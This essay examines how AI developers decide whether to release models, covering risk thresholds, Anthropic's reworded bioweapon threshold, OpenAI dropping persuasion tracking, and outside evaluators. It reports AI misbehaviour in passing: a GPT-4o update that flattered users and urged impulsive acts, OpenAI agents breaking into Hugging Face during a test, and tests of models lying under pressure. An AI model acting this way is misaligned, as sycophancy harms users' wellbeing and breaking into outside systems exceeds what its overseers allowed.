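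### Working out an acceptable probability

Suppose that releasing a model brings a guaranteed benefit B and, with probability p, also causes a harm H, measured on the same scale. The expected harm is p × H, so the benefit outweighs it when p is less than B/H.

If the benefit is 10 and the harm would be 1,000, release is favoured as long as p is below 1%. If the harm would be 10,000, the limit falls to 0.1%.

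At the testers' estimate of 0.5%, a harm of 1,000 gives an expected harm of 5, so the company should release the model. If the harm is 10,000, the expected harm rises to 50 and the company should not release it. Two executives could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about the release, because one thinks an attack on hospitals is ten times as bad as the other does. Fixing the limit at 1% favours one executive's judgement over the other's, even if the framework's writers never did the calculation.

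The sum also combines everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets them. In the earlier example, release would prevent 200 break-ins, mostly at large firms, and cause 40, mostly at small clinics. Someone who thinks harm to the clinics deserves extra weight can count each of the 40 more heavily. If each counts as more than five prevented break-ins, the harm outweighs the benefit. The calculation works with any weight, so someone has to decide which one to use.

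Consent can also change the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that workers in any large group should face a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 1,000. Its figure was 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. A death is equally bad in either case, but the public gets more protection partly because workers have some choice about their jobs and earn a living from them. The clinics in the example are more like the public, because they didn't choose the risk and don't share in the revenue.

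The formula also compares releasing the model now with never releasing it, which leaves out the option of waiting. If the benefit is 10, the harm is 1,000 and the probability of harm is 0.5%, releasing now is worth 10 minus 5, or 5. If the company instead waits a month, it loses 1 unit of benefit but learns for certain whether the harm would occur, and it releases the model only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 99.5% of 9, or almost 9, so it is much better than releasing now even though the original probability was under the 1% limit.

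Real tests are never that good, but waiting for a much worse test can still be worthwhile. Waiting matters most when a company cannot undo the release. If the company could withdraw the model before most of the harm occurred, releasing now would look better. It can do something like this with a model on its own servers, but not with published weights.

Some people would object to the sum at a more basic level, holding that a company may not expose a stranger to serious harm just because other people would gain more than she would lose. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't capture this view, because it would forbid anything with the slightest chance of hurting someone, including driving to work. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that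 works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but they can all use the roads. A clinic that gets nothing from the flaw-finding model has a complaint under this test, which free repairs might partly answer.

### Two criteria with numbers in them

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stated an unusually exact criterion in the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that it is supposed to refuse. xAI also required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

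A model could pass the refusal test and still answer 49 out of 1,000 similar attempts, or almost 50,000 out of a million. An attacker can also reword a question and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The true figure could be much lower, because a model may refuse some questions however often people ask.

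Whether 49 answers are too many depends on what they contain. Most might be useless to an attacker, or one might supply the missing step in making a weapon, but the criterion counts them all equally. To justify 1 in 20, xAI would need rough estimates of how many restricted queries people send, how often an answer leads to harm and how bad that harm is. It stated the figure without deriving it from such estimates.

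The criterion still has a big advantage over a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", because anyone with the same test questions could check whether a model had met it. If the company later changed the figure to 1 in 10, readers could see that the criterion had become more lenient without having to interpret its wording.

In its own policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers on the scale of threats to human existence. For regulatory purposes, it uses a broader definition that includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would meet the regulatory definition but probably not the policy's.

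The justification for the 50-death threshold seems to be legal. Anthropic says that its policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, and that separate documents cover laws that set specific figures, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Obeying the law is a good reason for a company to adopt a number, but it leaves legislators to justify why that number should be 50.

The figures also imply a comparison between deaths and money. If 50 deaths were exactly as bad as $1 billion in damage, each death would equal $20 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm pairs thousands of deaths or grave injuries with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which suggests a rate nearer $100 million. Probably nobody intended either rate. The writers needed a point at which an event was bad enough to count, and chose round numbers for each kind of harm.

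Anthropic's regulatory figures define how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they don't set a maximum acceptable probability. A developer could agree that 51 deaths would be a catastrophe and still have to decide whether to accept a 1% chance of one.

### How Anthropic reworded a weapons threshold

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found a problem with the wording of its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It admitted that under a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave would-be makers of such weapons significant help by making them more productive in general. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold as the company understood it, and said it would probably revise the text. The revision took effect seven weeks later, on 26 May.

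| | Wording in April 2026 | Revised wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people create or obtain the weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier | Harder to cross |
| Who is using it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
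| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| What the help is compared with | Not stated in the threshold | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |

Anthropic explained in one line of its public change log that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

There is a good case that Anthropic was correcting a badly drafted rule. If a model crosses a threshold by helping a weapons team write emails faster, the threshold doesn't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The company announced the problem before it changed the text. Its testers were already looking for help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, which is close to the new standard. An earlier version of the policy had described something similar, in which a team with the skills of newly qualified biologists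 could come close to a state-backed weapons programme. The revision also made the threshold stricter about the size of the catastrophe, which a company trying only to avoid crossing it would have little reason to do.

The case for suspicion depends mostly on what happened two weeks after the change, when Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted access. Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

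That is much more than faster emails, and most readers would call it significant help, so Anthropic's April defence doesn't cover Mythos 5 very well. The old wording might still not have applied, because it required weapons far worse than COVID-19 and the company did not claim the model's help extended that far. But the change in wording made it considerably easier to say the model fell short.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how much now depends on what "substitute" means. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the relevant fungus, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that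 the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

The model seems to have made up for missing expertise in this exercise, but the sample was only six pairs, and the task was to protect a crop, not to build a weapon. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model was near the threshold, and thought that replacing world-class experts might now be possible in a few areas. But it gave more weight to the model's weakness at coming up with open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors.

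Critics have focused on how easily a company can talk itself into a change like this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only replacing experts and neglects other routes to a weapon. He also thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he thinks the bar for relaxing them is too low, especially when a model is waiting for release.

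The change probably affected how Anthropic described Mythos 5 more than what it did with the model. Although the company had found that the threshold was not crossed, it added filters to Fable 5 to block advanced biology research and limited the underlying biological abilities to vetted users. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to discuss whether it met its own recommendations for the industry. It would have struggled to show that it did, since it conceded that a determined state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities. But those recommendations don't bind the company, so it could have released the model anyway.

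Later assessments have continued to place models close to the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. In September, Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

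The April problem looks like a real drafting error, but the repair also made a much harder case easier. A developer can reduce the suspicion this creates by judging the next model under both wordings and publishing both answers, so that readers can see whether the new wording changed the result.

### Asking developers to state the risk they accept

Some researchers want companies to state directly how much risk would be too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made an early proposal for such limits, which they call risk thresholds, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company might, for example, limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold, by contrast, describes what a model can do.

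A risk threshold deals with what people care about, but a company can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long accident records that safety engineers use in older industries. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended that companies decide on an acceptable risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when they make decisions. They thought that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk.

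By 2025, most companies had made little progress in defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would have scored badly. Scoring also involved some judgement.

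Stelling and colleagues give two good reasons for putting the risk tolerance in writing. First, a company that doesn't state a tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts whatever risk remains, but outsiders will find an unstated tolerance hard to examine. Second, a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. If Anthropic had published what probability of a new biological weapon it would accept, readers could have asked whether that figure changed along with the wording in May.

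The European Union now asks developers for something similar in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter must describe and justify how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable levels based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

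The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so each developer still chooses its own. A developer could, in principle, defend almost any level, and two developers could sincerely justify very different levels to the EU's AI Office. But the code requires developers to give reasons that officials can question, and to record how and why they change their frameworks. If a company rewords a threshold shortly before releasing a model that comes close to it, a regulator could reasonably expect more than a one-line explanation.

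## What happens to questions the framework does not cover?

A threshold can settle a question about a model only if the framework covers that question, and every framework leaves some questions out. A framework may omit a kind of harm, such as political manipulation, or exclude harms below a certain severity, however many people suffer them. It may also apply only to certain models, usually the most advanced, or take effect only at a certain stage, such as public release.

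A company can leave a harm out of its framework and still deal with it elsewhere, if a specific team or policy takes up the question early enough and with enough authority to affect the release.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattack, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The worry was that someone might use a model to manipulate people on a large scale, perhaps to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk.

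Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion. If a later model had reached the next level and stayed there, the old rule would have blocked its release. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. There is no public evidence that it did so to avoid blocking a release, but the timing worried some observers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

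OpenAI's main reason was its definition of severe harm, which covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The harm from a model that helped somebody steal an election might not qualify, even if everyone agreed that the result was a disaster.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops ways to label the origin of digital content, and to its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. The company said it would keep investigating misuse, including organised influence campaigns.

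OpenAI was going to stop its pre-release assessments of how persuasive its models are. Labels and laws don't measure that, though they may well do more against propaganda than any test of a single model.

One AI safety researcher, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the change because he thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons. Persuasion can be used for good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, replied that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments.

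The difficulty of testing is a fair point, although OpenAI had rated its models for persuasion until then. But that difficulty doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether. The company took nuclear and radiological threats off its main list at the same time, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It moved those threats to a second list, of dangers to research further, and promised to consult American national security officials. A critic writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion was not even on that second list.

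OpenAI has since brought persuasion back into its policies, but only to a limited extent. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks the company considers, but OpenAI admits that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk. It already estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI has people who look for manipulation once a model is in use, but it still has no settled way to judge the danger beforehand.

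### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in the same week that it revised the framework. The company said it omitted the card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

GPT-4.1 was nevertheless a strong model. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred its websites to those of GPT-4o, an earlier model, 80% of the time. The company also said that GPT-4.1 matched or improved on GPT-4.5 in many important abilities and would replace it in the service for outside developers. OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, reporting no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. Developers would therefore have to move from GPT-4.5 to a comparable model that had no system card.

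There is a sensible argument for this. OpenAI's framework is meant for releases that could plausibly reach a new threshold, and a model about as capable as one the company has already tested probably won't. Repeating every test would take time that staff could spend on a more dangerous model.

The argument is weaker for the other things in a system card, because a model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still be easier to talk into breaking the rules. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it also published a page of safety results, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported. The results were mixed. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on resisting trick prompts collected from people, but only 0.23 on an academic test of the same kind, behind o3 and the small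 GPT-4o-mini.

OpenAI may have had these figures all along, since it never said that it hadn't run the tests. By the time it published them, developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month. The scores were also not a full system card, because they did not include the company's reasons for releasing the model.

Bogen complained that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI's framework gives two examples of frontier models, o1 and o3, and leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a joint top score of 75% on one of their transparency measures, which takes account of whether a company commits to documenting its models. But a promise to publish system cards is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep it and still decide which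 models it applies to.

The 2025 revision narrowed the framework in another way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out on X that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it was not strictly obliged to do.

Even a model with a long system card can change after the card is published. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI sells access to dated versions of the model, such as one from 7 August 2025, but its forty-page card refers only to general names like "gpt-5-thinking". An outside auditor therefore can't tell which version produced the published scores, or whether the version now in use would reproduce them.

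### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

A harm can affect hundreds of millions of people and still be too small for OpenAI's framework to cover. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a bad update had cost each user $100, the total would have been $50 billion, well below the company's threshold for severe harm.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for the harms its framework covers, so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. It relies on its other safety work to catch lesser harms, but that work failed to catch one ten days after OpenAI published the revised framework.

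On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for most users, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could affect people's mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the model.

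The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that had each looked useful alone. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

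Before release, OpenAI put the update through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. Tests for false statements and deception existed too, though OpenAI used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.
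- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests that OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal it, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, and one of the trial's measures was how often users pressed thumbs-up.

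The expert testers did better, although none explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether these "subjective flags", as it called them, justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update, mainly because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as it should. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

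OpenAI had other reviews that could have caught the problem, and the people in charge could have stopped the launch, so the framework's definition of severe harm is not solely to blame. Keeping persuasion as a tracked category would not obviously have helped, since the update was not a new frontier model and flattering a user is different from changing his vote.

Many people at OpenAI were already working on sycophancy or related problems. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on models. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, it said its research on emotional well-being would continue. It did, but the research was not yet part of launch review, so its findings could not stop a release.

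OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its review. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the trial results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

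These changes give an expert tester's unease more weight than it had in April. OpenAI also addressed the problem in training, and its *GPT-5 System Card* lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the advances in the company's next main model. A future launch team will still find it unpleasant to stop a version that users like when a few colleagues find it odd, but a written commitment makes that easier.

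### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

A framework can also leave out the main reason for a company's decision. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to using it for cybersecurity. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

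Anthropic had assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. It rated the danger of the model acting against its developers' wishes very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic was least comfortable about whether the model was speeding up AI research. It decided the model had not crossed its threshold for this risk, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

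In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic explained that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had weighed the model's value to defenders against its value to attackers, a question that the policy's thresholds did not cover, and chosen the more cautious option.

A model can therefore meet every requirement in a framework even though its developer thinks the public shouldn't have it. Anyone who looked only at the April assessment under the policy would have expected a general release.

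Anthropic used its discretion here to do more than its rules required, although people usually worry that discretion will let a company avoid its rules. It gave up general sales of its most capable model. It also wrote a full system card, which it had never done before for a model without general release.

But the policy's thresholds would not have stopped Anthropic from deciding the other way. If a competitor had been about to launch something similar, or if the company had needed the money, it could have sold the model to everyone and still truthfully reported that hacking ability crossed none of its thresholds. Critics could have called that reckless, but not a breach of the thresholds. Software users were relying on the judgement of people at Anthropic, which seems to have been good on this occasion.

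The system card also explains the decision in only a few sentences, giving much more space to assessments that didn't determine it. It has a separate section on the model's cyber abilities and says that wide access could help attackers. But it doesn't say how large a benefit to small security teams would have justified the risk, or what would have to change before Anthropic released such a model to everyone. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards for future models with general access, but a cyber threshold would have required it to be more specific.

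### When does deployment begin?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. The company had never held such a review before. Some of the outside partners also had the model weeks before the announcement on 7 April.

Their early access led to a dispute about when Anthropic had to publish the extra discussion of risks that its policy requires for a significantly more capable model. The version of the policy then in force required this once the company had "publicly deployed" the model. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, and some outside readers argued that this was too late.

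They pointed out that in the system card, Anthropic treated the duty as applying to Mythos Preview, even though the general public still couldn't use the model. Anthropic apparently thought that giving a model to selected organisations could count as public deployment. If so, they argued, the duty must have begun when the first partners got access. Those partners were large technology companies whose products reach most of the internet, so it would be strange to leave them out and count the roughly 40 organisations that joined later.

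Another reader defended Anthropic by arguing that, in the ordinary sense of "public", a model is publicly deployed once members of the public can use it. On that reading, Anthropic did not yet owe anyone the discussion, and the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier plan for general release. One person replied that a company should not get the benefit of the doubt when it writes an ambiguous promise. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the criticism publicly.

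The ordinary meaning of the word favours Anthropic, but the system card makes that defence harder to make. There, Anthropic paraphrased its duty as applying "if we release a model" that is significantly more capable, and it clearly thought it was releasing one.

A similar argument arose over staff use. The policy gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model that posed "significant risks" beyond those of its public models, and 42 days passed between 24 February and 7 April. Anthropic had found one kind of risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that counts as significant depends on whether the word refers to the size of the risk or of the increase. The policy also set no deadline for deciding whether an internal model met this description, so the 30 days might not start until Anthropic made that decision.

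The person who raised these objections thought they mattered little for the chance of a catastrophe, and mainly cared whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist. That seems about right, but the dispute also exposed a practical gap. The policy had rules for models used inside the company and for models released to the public, but didn't make clear which applied to a model shared with a few dozen partners. Developers now often release their most dangerous capabilities this way, as OpenAI later did with Astra's advanced cyber functions.

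OpenAI's 2025 framework covered some internal use, which a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called a big improvement on the previous version. But the critic also noted that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high rating triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally increase as the models become more capable. OpenAI has since introduced the stage reviews described earlier, and reports that it monitors all internal uses in which a frontier model has access to tools.

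### Reasons for leaving questions out

Nobody could review every effect of a general-purpose model before release, so some limit is unavoidable. A narrow review also has real advantages.

One reason to keep a framework's scope narrow is that its reviewers have limited expertise. Specialists in biological weapons have no special insight into elections or loneliness, so their verdicts on those subjects would deserve less trust than their verdicts on weapons. A narrow scope also protects their time. If a release team must consider every complaint about a model, it may spend most of the week on common complaints and very little on an unlikely disaster.

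Outsiders can also hold a company to a rule more easily when it covers a specific subject. They can ask whether OpenAI finished its cyber tests before releasing a model, whereas a promise to "consider all harms" would be nearly impossible to break. This advantage depends on clear boundaries and disappears quickly without them, as the arguments over "frontier" and "public deployment" show.

The difficulty of testing for persuasion is a weaker reason to leave it out of the framework than it first appears. Meaningless test scores can do harm, because people may trust them. But sycophancy also looked like a matter of taste until it caused trouble, and OpenAI then started building tests for it within days. Sometimes a risk is hard to measure only because nobody has made measuring it a priority. OpenAI also promised to block launches on qualitative evidence where measurement fails, and it could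 do the same for persuasion.

The main objection to scope limits is that no one may be responsible for the harms they exclude, so a good limit specifies who is. Bengio and colleagues did this when they narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They listed the topics they had dropped from the previous edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and named a United Nations scientific panel among the bodies looking at broader concerns.

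Leaving privacy out of a report doesn't make anyone's privacy worse, but releasing a model exposes people to all of its effects at once, including the ones its reviewers were told to ignore. So referring a question to another team isn't enough if that team starts work only after the release.

| Question left out | Who took it up | When |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive OpenAI's models are | Staff who enforce usage rules and investigate misuse; the company is still developing a way to assess the risk | Mostly after release |
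| How safe GPT-4.1 is | OpenAI, on its public page of safety results | A month after release |
| Whether GPT-4o had become sycophantic | Researchers with no say over the launch, then the launch review itself | The review did so only after the withdrawal |
| Whether OpenAI's models are dangerous during testing | Reviewers at each stage of development | After the Hugging Face incident |
| Whether Mythos Preview would help hackers | Anthropic, using its discretion | Before any general release |

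Somebody eventually took up each of these questions, even though the frameworks omitted them. But Mythos Preview is the only case in which the answer clearly changed who got the model. The danger was obvious there because the model was breaking into real software during tests. A harm that builds up slowly, or falls on people who don't work in technology, is less likely to get that kind of attention.

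These cases aren't a fair sample, because they became known when something went wrong or an outsider complained. In many other cases, another team probably fixed the problem before launch, but companies rarely publish enough about those cases for anyone to count them.

A developer could make these questions easier to count by including in each system card a short list of the important ones its framework left out, with the team responsible for each and whether that team finished its work before release. The volunteer in the earlier example, who reads reports of flaws, would then have someone to write to when the release team told her that her problem was out of scope. If no team were listed for her question, the company would at least have to notice the gap before launch.

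## Which other bodies are asked, and what may they decide?

Developers send some release questions to people outside the company. OpenAI asks a council of psychologists and doctors about users' well-being, and several developers let non-profits or governments test their models before release. These bodies can advise, measure and sometimes publish, but their remits do not include the power to stop a release. An industry standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 might eventually have that power.

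### What each body is asked

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says that the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members and said their role was to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

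Outside evaluators mostly measure what models can do. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR publishes its findings but gets computing credits from the companies it works with. Evaluators who have no relationship with a developer often can't get full access to its models.

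The American and British governments each have a body that tests AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objects that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models for serious dangers. It has said since its early days that it is not a regulator.

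| Body | Question it considers | What its remit leaves out | Can it block a release? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | What healthy use of AI looks like, and which protections would help | The final decision; risks unrelated to well-being | No | OpenAI says it will share what comes out of the work |
| METR | How capable, and so how dangerous, a frontier model is | Most everyday harms, such as loss of privacy | No | Usually |
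| UK AI Security Institute | Whether a model poses serious security risks | Freedom of speech; certifying a model as safe | No | Some findings |
| CAISI | Whether a model poses national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks | Wider concerns, such as privacy | No | Some findings |
| US review under the June 2026 order | How well an advanced model can hack | Licensing or approving models | No | It has no duty to |
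| Standards body, as Hassabis proposed it | Whether a frontier model has dangerous cyber, biological or deceptive abilities | Weaker models from start-ups and universities | Not at first, but later it could keep a model off the US market | Its testing protocol |

None of these remits covers whether small clinics should bear a risk so that large firms can be safer, the question in the earlier example. METR or CAISI could help estimate how many break-ins to expect, but someone at the AI developer would still have to weigh the risk to the clinics against the benefit to the large firms.

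### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of how rarely the company gave in to ideas that would boost growth but conflict with its long-term goals. According to 404 Media, he paused for five seconds when she asked for an example, then said OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet.

Two months later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. Critics included the businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the plan to R-rated films and said the company would still forbid content that harms others and would respond differently to users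 in a mental-health crisis.

Altman's argument is partly on the merits. He thinks adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI, and many people would agree. The "moral police" remark is a weaker argument, about whether OpenAI has the authority to decide. Nobody elected OpenAI either to decide what adults may read or to offer erotica to hundreds of millions of people, so its lack of a mandate doesn't favour either choice.

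The comparison with films also depends on being able to check ages. A cinema can ask for identification at the door, whereas OpenAI was developing software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. Cuban doubted that the company could "age gate successfully enough".

OpenAI had introduced the expert council only hours before Altman announced the plan. The members could object in January 2026, when the company briefed them on its progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that they opposed the plan unanimously. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the content. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy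 suicide coach". The company had already told them that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

The members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI's software had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would let through about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, though many of them would never look for erotica. OpenAI did plan to limit the feature to text at launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

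The warning about dependency is harder to assess. Psychologists can help with the factual question of how many adults would become dependent. But whether a company may sell adults something that is bad for some of them is a contested value tradeoff, which people settle differently for alcohol and gambling. OpenAI had asked the council what healthy interactions look like, and answering that doesn't settle how much unhealthy interaction the company should allow. Still, a company ought to explain why it disagrees with a unanimous warning from experts it chose, and OpenAI does not seem to have done so publicly.

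In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying that it wanted to concentrate on other products. It also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided. Some employees had questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors doubted that the profits would justify the damage to the company's reputation.

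The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among those whose resistance led to the retreat, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. OpenAI had known their view since January and carried on. By late March, investors were uneasy, the company was cutting side projects, and newspapers had reported the council's warning. But OpenAI now wanted research on the same kind of attachment the council had warned about, which suggests that the advice had some influence.

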